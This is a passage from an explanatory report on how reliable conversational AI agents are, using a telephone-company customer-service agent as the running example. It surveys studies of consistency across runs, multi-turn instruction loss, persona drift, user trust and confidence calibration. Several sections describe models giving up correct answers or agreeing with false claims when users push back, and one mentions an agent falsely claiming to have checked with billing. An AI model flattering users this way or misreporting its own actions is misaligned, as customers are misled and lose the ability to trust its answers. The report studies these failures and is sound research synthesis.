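Scores are therefore comparable only if the agents had equal numbers of runs. Otherwise an agent could seem more consistent just because it had fewer runs. With equal numbers, the scores rank agents correctly on average but understate the differences between them (by a fifth if there are five runs). Multiplying the score by K, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1 removes the bias. With five runs, this turns 0.232 back into 0.04.

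### When variation is useful

Few customers mind if an agent words its apology differently each time, and a brainstorming tool would be nearly useless if it always suggested the same ideas. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues against deterministic inference in general. However, customers can get different wordings even when the server calculates scores repeatably, if the company gives each conversation a different seed. The company can also store the seed and reproduce any conversation that someone complains about, as long as the model, software and hardware stay the same.

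Disagreement between runs can also reveal mistakes. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had four models answer 200 questions ten times each by searching a set of documents. On questions where a model took at most two different paths, it was right 82 to 87 per cent of the time, against 41 to 65 per cent where it took four or more. Much of this gap arose because some questions were harder than others. When the agent answered only if three runs agreed, three of the four models got about 88 per cent of the questions they answered right, 6 to 14 points better than with a single run. However, they left roughly 40 to 45 per cent of the questions unanswered.

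This check takes three times as much computation and misses any mistake that the agent makes every time. In Mehta's study, these mistakes made up 61 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors but only 25 per cent of the older Llama 3.1's.

Two customers with the same refund claim are entitled to the same decision, and a company should not need a vote among several runs of a model to ensure this. A hybrid agent can use ordinary code to make the decision and a language model to talk to the customer. The wording can then vary, provided that the model passes the right facts to the code and reports the decision correctly.

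## Keeping to what was said earlier in a conversation

Few customers put everything the agent needs into one message. A customer might write, "I want to end my phone contract," and then add that she means the one for her tablet, that it has to run until the end of November, and that the last bill should go to a new address. A coherent agent uses all these facts when it acts and doesn't contradict what it has already told her.

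### What each design carries forward

ELIZA keeps almost nothing from earlier in a conversation. It can bring up the phone contract again later, but the user's earlier remark doesn't affect how ELIZA interprets the next remark.

A form-filling system keeps facts in slots, so once the date slot contains 30 November, the date stays there whatever the customer talks about next.

The neural networks of the mid-2010s had no slots and usually took in only the last message or the last few. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016) gives the example of a network trained on Twitter exchanges that answered Los Angeles, Madrid and England when asked in three different ways where it lived. In 2021, Nie and colleagues published DECODE, a collection of conversations in which people deliberately wrote a last line that contradicts something the same speaker said earlier. They used it to train a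 program that detects contradictions and can also help a chatbot choose among possible replies.

A language-model agent normally receives the whole transcript, up to a maximum length, before each reply, so it has access to every fact in that text. But the transcript also contains the agent's earlier replies, including any wrong guesses. If a customer first says October and then corrects it to November, a slot-filling system stores only November. The transcript contains both months, so the model has to work out at every turn which statements still hold.

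### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models keep to what was said earlier in a conversation. They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces called shards. The first shard gives the general aim, and each of the others adds one fact.

One of their examples is a school maths problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. When the problem is given in pieces, the first piece is "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will probably give three hours, which it must then abandon.

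The researchers compared three conditions. In the full condition, the model received the original instruction in one message. In the concatenated condition, it received all the shards in one message, as a list. In the sharded condition, GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who revealed at most one shard per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best and rephrasing it. The model got no warning that more facts would follow.

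The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and calls to software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about 20 documents. Laban's team tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each instruction ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

With the concatenated shards, the models kept 95 per cent of their full scores on average, so splitting the instructions had lost little information. In the sharded condition, every model did worse on every task. The average drop was 39 per cent relative to the full score, and individual models lost between 34 and 50 per cent. GPT-4.1 was one of the strongest models in the test:

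| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

On the first four tasks, where an answer is either right or wrong, the sharded condition had one advantage. The model could make several attempts, with the conversation ending as soon as one was right, whereas it had only one attempt in the other two conditions.

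The number of pieces made little difference. In a smaller experiment, the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, and both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with just two.

The kind of task mattered more. When the researchers gave the same two models a German document two sentences at a time, translation quality did not fall. Each sentence can be translated more or less separately, but a new fact about the snowballs changes the whole answer. By the same logic, an agent should be fairly reliable when a customer reports a fault and then asks for a copy of a bill, but more likely to make mistakes when she gives the facts that determine her leaving fee one by one.

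### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban's team wanted to know whether the models had become less able to do the tasks or just less dependable. For each instruction, they took the scores from the ten runs, S, and calculated two measures:

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude is therefore roughly the score of a good run, and unreliability is the gap in score between a good run and a bad one. The researchers averaged both over all the instructions.

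The paper's worked example shows the difference between losing aptitude and losing reliability. Suppose a model's average score on ten instructions falls from 90 to 60. If the model always solves six of them and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the last, its aptitude is still 90, but its unreliability is also 90.

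Aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average from the full condition to the sharded condition, and unreliability rose by 112 per cent. A model's good and bad runs on the same sharded instruction were about 50 points apart. The more able models were also more reliable in the full condition, but all the models were about equally unreliable in the sharded condition.

These figures somewhat understate the loss of ability. When each run scores either 0 or 100, a model that solves an instruction in two of ten runs gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does a model that solves it in eight. A model that dropped from ten successes to two would therefore show no loss of aptitude. The results show that models can often still complete the task in conversation, but a customer who has one conversation cares more about the average score, which fell by well over a third.

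### Four proposed causes

Laban and colleagues looked through the conversations for explanations and proposed four.

The models answer too early. On the programming and maths tasks, conversations averaged a score of 31 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. Some of this difference may come from the instructions, since a vague opening shard may lead the model to ask questions, while a more specific one may lead it to answer prematurely.

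They also build on their earlier attempts instead of starting again. Answers grew longer with each attempt, and on most tasks the final answers were 20 to 300 per cent longer than answers to the full instruction. Even the correct programs were 27 per cent longer, which suggests they still contained parts of earlier guesses.

The third proposed cause is that models neglect the middle of the conversation. In the summarising task, the user supplied new documents at every turn. By the eighth turn, 20 per cent of the model's citations were to the latest documents, but only 8 per cent each were to those from the second and third turns.

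Finally, the models write too much. For each model and instruction, the researchers ranked the ten runs by average reply length. On five of the six tasks, the runs with the shortest replies scored higher than those with the longest, averaging 55 compared with 43 on programming, for example. The researchers suggest that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said. But failure could also make replies longer, because a conversation that goes wrong continues for more turns, and later answers tend to be longer.

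The two models that reasoned before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average.

### Repeating the facts

If a model loses track of the facts, one remedy is to repeat them. Laban's team tried two ways of doing this on four of the tasks. In the first, called recap, the user restates everything in one last message. In the second, called snowball, every message repeats all the earlier facts and adds a new one.

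| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Sharded, then recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The recap recovered about half the loss, but it requires knowing which message will be the customer's last, and an agent seldom knows that. The snowball method can run during an ordinary conversation, and it recovered 31 per cent of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18 per cent for GPT-4o.

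The recap result also suggests that the model's own wrong attempts do harm. The final message contains the same facts as the concatenated instruction, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with it. The main difference is the transcript above the message, which includes those attempts. This is stronger evidence of the harm than the lengths of the answers.

Removing the randomness of sampling reduced unreliability much less in sharded conversations than with single messages. When a single message gave the full instructions, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. In sharded conversations, both models still had about 30 points of unreliability, even when the simulated user also ran at temperature 0. A single changed token may alter the user's next message and everything after it.

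Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to start again when a conversation goes badly. The user can ask the model to list everything they have told it so far, then paste the list into a new conversation. This puts the facts in one message and leaves out the model's wrong attempts. Few customers of a telephone company would think of doing this, but the company's software could do it for them.

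### Forgetting or misunderstanding

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, built software of roughly this kind and proposed a different explanation for the losses. They see early guessing as a reasonable result of training models to be helpful, since people dislike an assistant that keeps asking questions. They attribute the losses to the model misreading how a particular person talks. If the user sees a wrong answer and only adds another fact, the model may take this as approval of the answer.

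They express this as a sum over the things the user might want. If C is the conversation so far, R the response and I a possible intention, then

P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Suppose a model carries out a task correctly 95 per cent of the time when it has understood what the user wants, but understands only 60 per cent of the time. Leaving aside lucky guesses, it succeeds in 57 per cent of conversations. Making it better at the task itself could add at most three percentage points.

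Liu's team put a second model, the mediator, between the user and the agent. The mediator reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, and the agent answers only that request. Another model writes a short list of rules for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with the full versions of the same instructions. The researchers used five examples per task for this comparison and removed them from the test.

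They tested the mediator on the same four tasks, with the shards in a logical order. The table gives the average scores. For GPT-5.2 with full instructions, the paper reports an average of 92.7, but the four task scores average 91.1.

| Model | Full | Sharded | Sharded, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

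GPT-5.2 was much newer than Laban's 15 models, yet on these four tasks combined it lost more than each of them except the smallest ones. So the problem still existed in early 2026. The mediator recovered more than half of the loss for each model.

Two other remedies barely helped. Adding a summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6 to 54.7, and adding a memory system that stores facts about the user raised it to 56.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models failed to work out how the facts applied, rather than forgetting them.

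That conclusion is plausible, but this test does not establish their broader claim that larger or better-trained models cannot close the gap. They argue that the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intention. That is true in the early turns, but by the last turn the user has revealed every shard, and the models do well when given the same shards as a list. The mediator could not have recovered 20 points by rewriting the conversation if the necessary facts had not been in it.

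One of the mediator's rules is to collect the facts that the user provided and ignore the AI's replies. This rule fits Laban's explanation at least as well. Some of the improvement may therefore come from hiding the agent's wrong attempts from it, regardless of what the mediator understands about the user. Giving the agent a plain list of the user's messages would test this, but the paper does not report such a comparison.

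### When the agent also searches documents

Many companies connect their agent to a search of their help pages, and the search query can also leave out what the customer said earlier. If a customer asks about the fee for ending a tablet contract and then writes, "And if I wait until November?", a search for that last message alone will probably find nothing useful.

Handa and Azad (2026) studied this in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* using 750 questions that require facts from several documents. They simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models and seven search methods, under the same three conditions that Laban's team used. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words matched the correct answer.

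Splitting the question lowered the average score by 5.1 points, or 11.7 per cent, when the software searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 7.1 points when it searched with only the latest message. These losses are smaller than those in Laban's study, probably in part because the answers were names, dates and other short facts, which give a model less to carry over from a wrong attempt.

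Handa and Azad used the concatenated condition to separate two sources of loss. The difference in score between the full question and the list of shards shows the effect of rephrasing, and the difference between the list and the conversation shows the effect of spreading the facts over several turns. BM25, a standard method that matches words, lost 11.7 points from rephrasing but regained 5.2 in conversation because it could search again at each turn. HippoRAG, which first uses a language model to pick out the names in the question, lost 1.4 points from rephrasing and another 3.4 in conversation.

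Better searching would not remove the whole loss. When the software found every necessary document in both conditions, the answers in conversation still scored 11.6 points lower. Unreliability, measured over five runs, rose 47 per cent, from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points.

The models differed more here than in Laban's study. OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, the best model in both conditions, lost 5.4 points, while Google's Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7, although its unreliability nearly doubled. Restating the earlier messages removed the whole loss for the search methods that first pick out names or keywords, and part of the loss for the others.

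### Giving up a right answer

An agent can also give a correct answer and then change it because the customer questions it. For example, it might correctly say that the leaving fee is $60, then take that back when the customer asks, "Isn't that only for business accounts?"

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, asked models multiple-choice questions and followed each with nine repetitions of "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". With "Think again", the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash on maths questions fell from about 41 per cent to a low of 30 per cent. When the researchers repeated only the question, its accuracy changed by less than three percentage points, so the length of the conversation does not explain the drop.

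They found that two probabilities describe this decline fairly well. If a model changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability a, and a wrong answer to a right one with probability b, its accuracy moves towards

b / (a + b)

however accurate it was at the start. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, a model that begins with 80 per cent of its answers right has 73 per cent right after one challenge, and ends up near 33 per cent if the challenges go on long enough.

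These were small or older models. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2, on medical exam questions and published clinical cases. They first asked each model to choose between the right answer and a wrong one. If it chose correctly, they suggested another wrong answer at each later turn and counted any switch as failure.

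On each of the three sets of questions, at least 14 of the 17 models did worse this way than when they saw all the options at once. The researchers call this loss the conversation tax. Some of it arises because each wrong suggestion gives the model another chance to err. A model with a 90 per cent chance of rejecting each wrong suggestion has only a 73 per cent chance of rejecting three in a row. But the same thing happens when a patient proposes one illness after another.

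The models were even worse at sticking to "none of the above", which was the safe choice when the correct answer had been removed. On the licensing-exam questions, accuracy fell by 16 points on average between the single presentation and the conversation, while the rate of correct abstention fell by 32. On the clinical cases, GPT-5.2 lost 2.3 points when it had to keep to a correct answer and 29.5 when it had to keep abstaining.

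When models did answer after first saying they didn't know, they often accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. The telephone company's agent might correctly say it doesn't know whether a voicemail greeting can be saved. If the customer then asks, "Can't I just download it from my account page?", the agent may agree whether or not that page exists.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, analysed when models give way. They borrowed their method, survival analysis, from medicine, where researchers use it to study how long patients live after treatment. Here, the event is the first wrong answer after a right one. If h(t) is the chance of this happening at turn t in a conversation that has had no error so far, the chance of getting through T turns without an error is

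S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

Li and colleagues applied this to nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received up to eight follow-up messages containing misleading claims, insults or appeals to experts. An abrupt change of subject or tone from one user message to the next sharply raised the risk of an error. Greater total change over the conversation was associated with a lower risk, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model adapts. It may also be a selection effect, because only conversations that have already gone many turns without an error can accumulate much change.

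A simple statistical model based on these features flagged most failing conversations several turns before the first wrong answer, with a modest number of false alarms. A company could use these warnings to bring in an employee. The model would first have to be retrained on ordinary conversations, since few customers work through a list of eight tactics.

### Staying in character

A company may also give its agent a persona, with a name, a tone and a role. If the agent says that it is an automated assistant and ten messages later says that it has "been with the company for six years", it has contradicted both its instructions and its earlier statement.

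Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of drift in models playing a therapy patient, a student and a partner for small talk. They describe simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a single exchange, and school pupils who suddenly reason like postgraduates. One likely reason is that developers train models to be helpful and pleasant, which makes them less likely to stay in a gloomy or difficult character.

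The researchers used another language model as a judge and defined three scores:

- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the persona in the prompt.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that contradict none of the speaker's earlier lines.
- Question-and-answer consistency compares answers about the character drawn from the conversation so far with answers drawn from the original description.

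The line-to-line score is harder to keep up as a conversation grows. If a new line has a 1 per cent chance of contradicting any given earlier line, and the chances are independent, the second line contradicts an earlier line 1 per cent of the time and the twentieth does so 17 per cent of the time. A fair comparison between two agents therefore needs conversations of similar length.

Reminders in the prompt to stay in character did not prevent the drift. When Abdulhai's team used the scores as rewards in further training, inconsistency fell by more than 55 per cent. This shows that training can reduce the drift, but the team used the same judge-based scores for training and evaluation, so the models may partly have learned to produce answers that the judge scores highly.

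More reasoning does not guarantee that a model keeps to a commitment. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) had eight mostly small or older models play a game in which they could take a small reward at any time or wait 20 steps for a larger one. About one run in six ended early. Among those runs, explanations with more words like "because" and "however" were more often contradictory, but the rate rose only from 0.4 to 1.9 per cent. The researchers counted an explanation as contradictory if it contained statements in favour of both waiting and taking the reward, which a model could easily produce by weighing up both options.

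### How far simulated users resemble customers

Nearly all these results come from conversations in which a program played the user. Laban's team checked 200 of theirs by hand and found simulation errors that affected the result in about 2 per cent. This shows that the simulated users followed their instructions, but not that they behaved like people.

Laban and colleagues think their test probably underestimates the problem. Unlike real customers, the users in the test always state their aim first, eventually supply every fact the agent needs, and never misunderstand a term or give up in frustration.

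But people also often say so when they see a wrong answer, whereas Laban's simulated users mostly just add the next fact, which is why Liu and colleagues call them passive. "No, you've forgotten that two melt every 15 minutes" tells the model it made a mistake, while "Oh, and two melt every 15 minutes" only gives it the fact. People also don't always deliver their requests in pieces. Laban's team cites a study by Chang and colleagues in which people reproduced complete questions in a chat, and gave everything the model needed 34 per cent of the time.

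Some of these differences would make failures more common with real customers and others less common, and it is not obvious which effect is larger. The 39 per cent drop is therefore a poor estimate of how often a customer's conversation will fail. The comparisons within the experiments are sounder, because the same simulated user took part in the sharded conversations with and without a recap or a mediator. Judging by Abdulhai's results, though, a model that plays a confused or angry customer may become clear and polite after a few turns, which would make the agent's work easier.

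### Slots and changes of mind

A form-filling system would not have trouble with the melting snowballs, because it calculates nothing until the form is full and so has no early guess to revise. Repeatedly asking "Are you sure?" does not change a date in a slot unless the designer has written a rule for it. But someone has to design the form in advance, and the system retains wrong values in the same way as right ones.

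Slots work much less well when the customer changes her mind. If she says, "Make it November instead," the program can overwrite the date, provided it recognises the correction. If she says, "Sorry, I meant my son's contract," it should replace the phone number and discard the leaving fee and perhaps the date, because both belonged to the other contract. It does this only if the designers recorded which slots depend on which.

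If she then asks, "Actually, would a cheaper plan make more sense?", she needs a different form. A simple program either repeats "When would you like it to end?" or opens the new form and loses what she has already entered. If she wants to leave only when the fee is under $50, the form may have no field for that condition.

A language model can usually make sense of all four remarks, at least in a short conversation. But the superseded facts stay in the transcript, and the agent may quote the fee for the wrong contract several turns later.

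A hybrid agent can combine form-filling with a language model. After each message, the language model updates a written record of what the customer wants. If she has changed a value, ordinary code deletes any others that depended on it. The agent then acts on the record instead of the transcript. Liu's mediator works similarly, but it writes its record as a paragraph and starts from scratch each time. None of these studies compared a hybrid with a pure form-filling system or a pure language model on the same conversations, so it is uncertain how much a hybrid would help.

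Asking the customer to confirm before an irreversible step lets her correct a wrong date, whichever part of the program caused it, just as in an intent-based system. She is less likely to notice something missing, such as the new address for the last bill, unless the agent mentions where the bill will go.

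## Whether failures and the effects of changes can be foreseen

A customer who knew that the agent tends to lose billing addresses would check the address before confirming. Most people know nothing so specific and form their expectations from how an agent talks and a handful of its answers. The company that runs the agent may not be able to predict failures much better if it cannot read what determines the replies.

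### What people read into an agent

The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes a 1967 article in which Weizenbaum describes his secretary trying ELIZA. She had watched him build it and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. In a 1976 book, he wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". This later became known as the ELIZA effect, which Douglas Hofstadter defined in 1995 as people's tendency to read far more understanding than is warranted into words that a computer strings together.

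The story of the secretary is weak evidence of delusion. The project has not managed to identify her, and her request for privacy does not show that she misjudged the program, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. Weizenbaum's 1966 article, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, is more relevant. He wrote that some people had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, though he did not say how many.

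The ELIZA effect matters for reliability if it leads people to expect the wrong behaviour. Someone who thinks ELIZA understands them will expect it to take account of a death they mentioned ten lines earlier. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes Weizenbaum's warning that people who act on a computer's output constantly have to judge its credibility, and that the illusion of understanding is easy to create. According to the paper, he had wanted to use ELIZA to study how people interpret such output, but the popularity of the DOCTOR script hindered this.

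*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that ChatGPT seems designed to encourage the ELIZA effect, because the plain meaning of what it writes can mislead users about how it works and what it can do. If the telephone company's agent writes "I've checked with the billing team" when it hasn't, the customer will expect the answer to be correct.

But a humanlike manner does not necessarily make an agent seem more capable. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,400 people in several countries, in which researchers varied a chatbot's design and sociability. Participants rated the most humanlike version significantly more humanlike than the least humanlike one, but they did not rate it significantly more intelligent or competent.

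*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants predicted a generative AI's choices. This measures what people expect an agent to do, which ratings do not. Participants tended to expect the AI to choose as people in general would, and also as they themselves would. They projected their own preferences onto the AI about as much as onto other people.

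### From one answer to the next

People also form expectations of an agent from what it has already got right or wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how they do this. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate.

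The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer did not change people's estimates for the second. A BERT model trained on the survey predicted fairly well which pairs would change people's estimates. It predicted a change after 46 per cent of wrong answers and 32 per cent of right ones.

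Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can give worse results if it leads people to use it for the wrong tasks. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The second model does at least as well on every question. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. If she asks it equally many questions on each, a third of its answers will be wrong, whereas the first model will make no mistakes if she uses it only for arithmetic.

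To find out whether real models mislead people in this way, the researchers compared BERT's predictions of people's estimates with the actual results of eight language models. For each question they calculated

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the chance of success that a person would predict. The weight α sets how much mistaken trust in a wrong answer counts compared with mistaken doubt about a right one. With α = 1, the measure suits someone who uses a model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong. With α = 99, it suits someone who wants to be 99 per cent sure.

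After scaling the averages to between 0 and 1, the researchers found that GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at α = 1, with 0.569, and lowest at α = 99, with 0.379. The differences at α = 99 were small, with all eight models scoring between 0.379 and 0.392. The calculation used 500 sampled pairs of questions, with BERT's predictions in place of people's own estimates, and the models are now obsolete. The calculus example doesn't depend on this calculation or these models, and it is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a higher test score will make fewer mistakes on the questions people choose to ask it.

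### Learning where an agent fails

Real users see more than one answer before they decide how much to rely on an agent. In Anthis, Cha and colleagues' *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

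Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants bid 23 cents on average if the tool had failed on easy diagrams and 25 if it had failed on hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more.

Bids also fell by only 6 cents as the number of errors rose. Someone who assumed that the tool would keep failing at the same rate, and who cared only about average winnings, would have lowered their maximum bid by 20 cents, from 45 to 35 to 25. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their skill may explain some of the low bids after one error. The main comparison also used average bids, which cannot show whether people had learned which diagrams would fail.

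Anthis and colleagues suggest that users care more about how clearly they can see a tool's limits than about whether those limits resemble a person's. People don't mind, for example, that a calculator is very good at arithmetic but cannot hold a conversation.

A model's explanations of its answers may make people more confident that they can predict its behaviour without making their predictions much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, and that small gain is uncertain with so few participants.

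Wrong explanations are especially unhelpful when users don't notice the mistake. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who spotted an error in a model's reasoning reported trusting the model much less, while those who missed the error trusted it almost as much as participants who saw sound reasoning. A customer who doesn't notice that an agent quoted the wrong fee has no reason to check the next one.

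Teaching people about a model's weaknesses seems more promising. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) sorted test questions into groups, including sizeable ones in which a model often erred. Users who learned these patterns became better at anticipating the model's errors, but the researchers found no similar improvement in how accurately person and model answered together. This may be because a user who knows that an agent is bad at dates may still not know the right date.

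Most users get no such lesson. The participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) were new to agents that carry out tasks on a computer and generally did not know what would happen when they sent a request. Some gave an agent only the first step, intending to supply the others later, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. They learned by trial and error, but the lessons applied only to the task at hand.

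### From Google Assistant to Gemini for Home

What people learn about an agent by trial and error can also go out of date when a company replaces it. Owners of Google's smart speakers had years to find out which commands Google Assistant accepted. Google is now replacing Google Assistant with Gemini for Home, which uses a language model.

Android Authority's *I upgraded to Gemini for Google Home, but I almost regret it* (2026) reports that, over a few weeks of use, Gemini understood far more than Google Assistant, which often replied that it did not understand. Gemini answered long and oddly worded questions that the reviewer would not have put to Google Assistant, but it was less dependable with some simple requests. Google Assistant had long accepted two commands joined by "and", such as one to turn off a light and another for the weather forecast. Gemini carried out both only about half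 the time.

The reviewer also asked how long to blanch broccoli before putting it in an air fryer. The speaker recognized "air fryer" as "Air France", and Gemini gave general instructions for blanching. When he repeated the question some days later, the speaker recognized it correctly and Gemini gave a completely different answer. The model received different words each time, so the change in its answer is not evidence of poor repeatability. The first answer is closer to a silent failure, because it sounded reasonable and the speaker had no screen to show him the recognition error.

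Complaints about Gemini for Home continued through 2026, but some users became more positive towards the end of the year. In November, *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) reported on a Reddit discussion in which several people said the assistant worked well. They mostly praised its speed, which a recent update had improved. Others still complained of mistakes and inconsistency.

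These are the impressions of one reviewer and some people who chose to post online, and nobody counted how often either agent failed. Google also removed features from the old assistant in 2024 and 2025, so the baseline for the comparison changed. Some users suspected Google of making Assistant worse on purpose so that they would switch. Steele partly supports them, writing that the 2025 removals were meant to move devices from Assistant to Gemini. Google said it made the earlier ones to focus on quality and reliability. It plans to retire Assistant on 2 August 2027, after which owners won't be able to compare the two.

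### An agent's estimate of its own success

Users would have less need to predict failures if the agent could predict them. The agent could attach a confidence score to each answer, and the company could pass the doubtful cases to its staff. Whether this works depends on the calibration and discrimination of the scores.

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers to which it gives 60 per cent, about 60 per cent should be correct. Discrimination is how well the figures separate right answers from wrong ones. An agent can have either property without the other. Suppose two agents each handle the same ten requests, and both get the same six right and four wrong:

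| Agent | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% each | 60% each | 60% |
| B | 95% each | 85% each | 91% |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, because it gives 60 per cent confidence to every request and gets 60 per cent of them right, but its figures are useless for deciding which requests to hand over. Agent B is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 91 per cent, yet if the company hands over every request below 90 per cent, its staff will receive exactly the four that the agent would get wrong.

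The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The ten requests give 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Agent A gives both answers the same confidence in all 24 pairs, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Agent B ranks all 24 correctly, so its AUROC is 1.

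After some testing, the company can correct for Agent B's overconfidence by reading 95 per cent as "right" and 85 per cent as "wrong". Relabelling cannot help Agent A. Overconfidence is still dangerous if the agent acts on its own figures. If the company told Agent B to go ahead whenever it was more than 80 per cent confident, it would carry out all ten requests, including the four it gets wrong.

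Real models can resemble Agent B, though with much weaker discrimination. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' predicted probabilities were often consistently too high or too low. In many tasks, these probabilities could still help decide when to abstain, because predictions with more extreme probabilities were more accurate.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success before attempting each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most models' estimates were better than chance at separating the tasks they could do from those they could not. Newer models were not generally better at this, though Anthropic's were improving.

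In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task, which the model could accept or decline. The model earned a dollar for each accepted task it completed and lost a dollar for each one it failed. They chose the tasks so that a model could do half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. If a model estimates its chance of success at 80 per cent, its expected gain from a contract is 60 cents, so it accepts. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high.

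Some models did better as the results came in. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. It had not become better at discriminating between tasks, but it now declined those with lower estimates. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many contracts as before and earned roughly nothing.

In the third experiment, models repaired software over many steps and gave a new estimate after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident even as they learned more about the problem. Only four of the ten models tested distinguished successes from failures significantly better after finishing than at the first step. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the latest models may behave differently. If the telephone company's agent has the same weakness, its confidence just before it ends a contract may be less reliable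 than its confidence when the customer first wrote.

People who know the subject may be better judges. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether models could predict the results of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on questions that human experts rated as more feasible, and the experts' ratings predicted accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. The telephone company could similarly ask experienced staff which requests are tricky and hand those over however confident the agent is.

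### Reading rules and running tests

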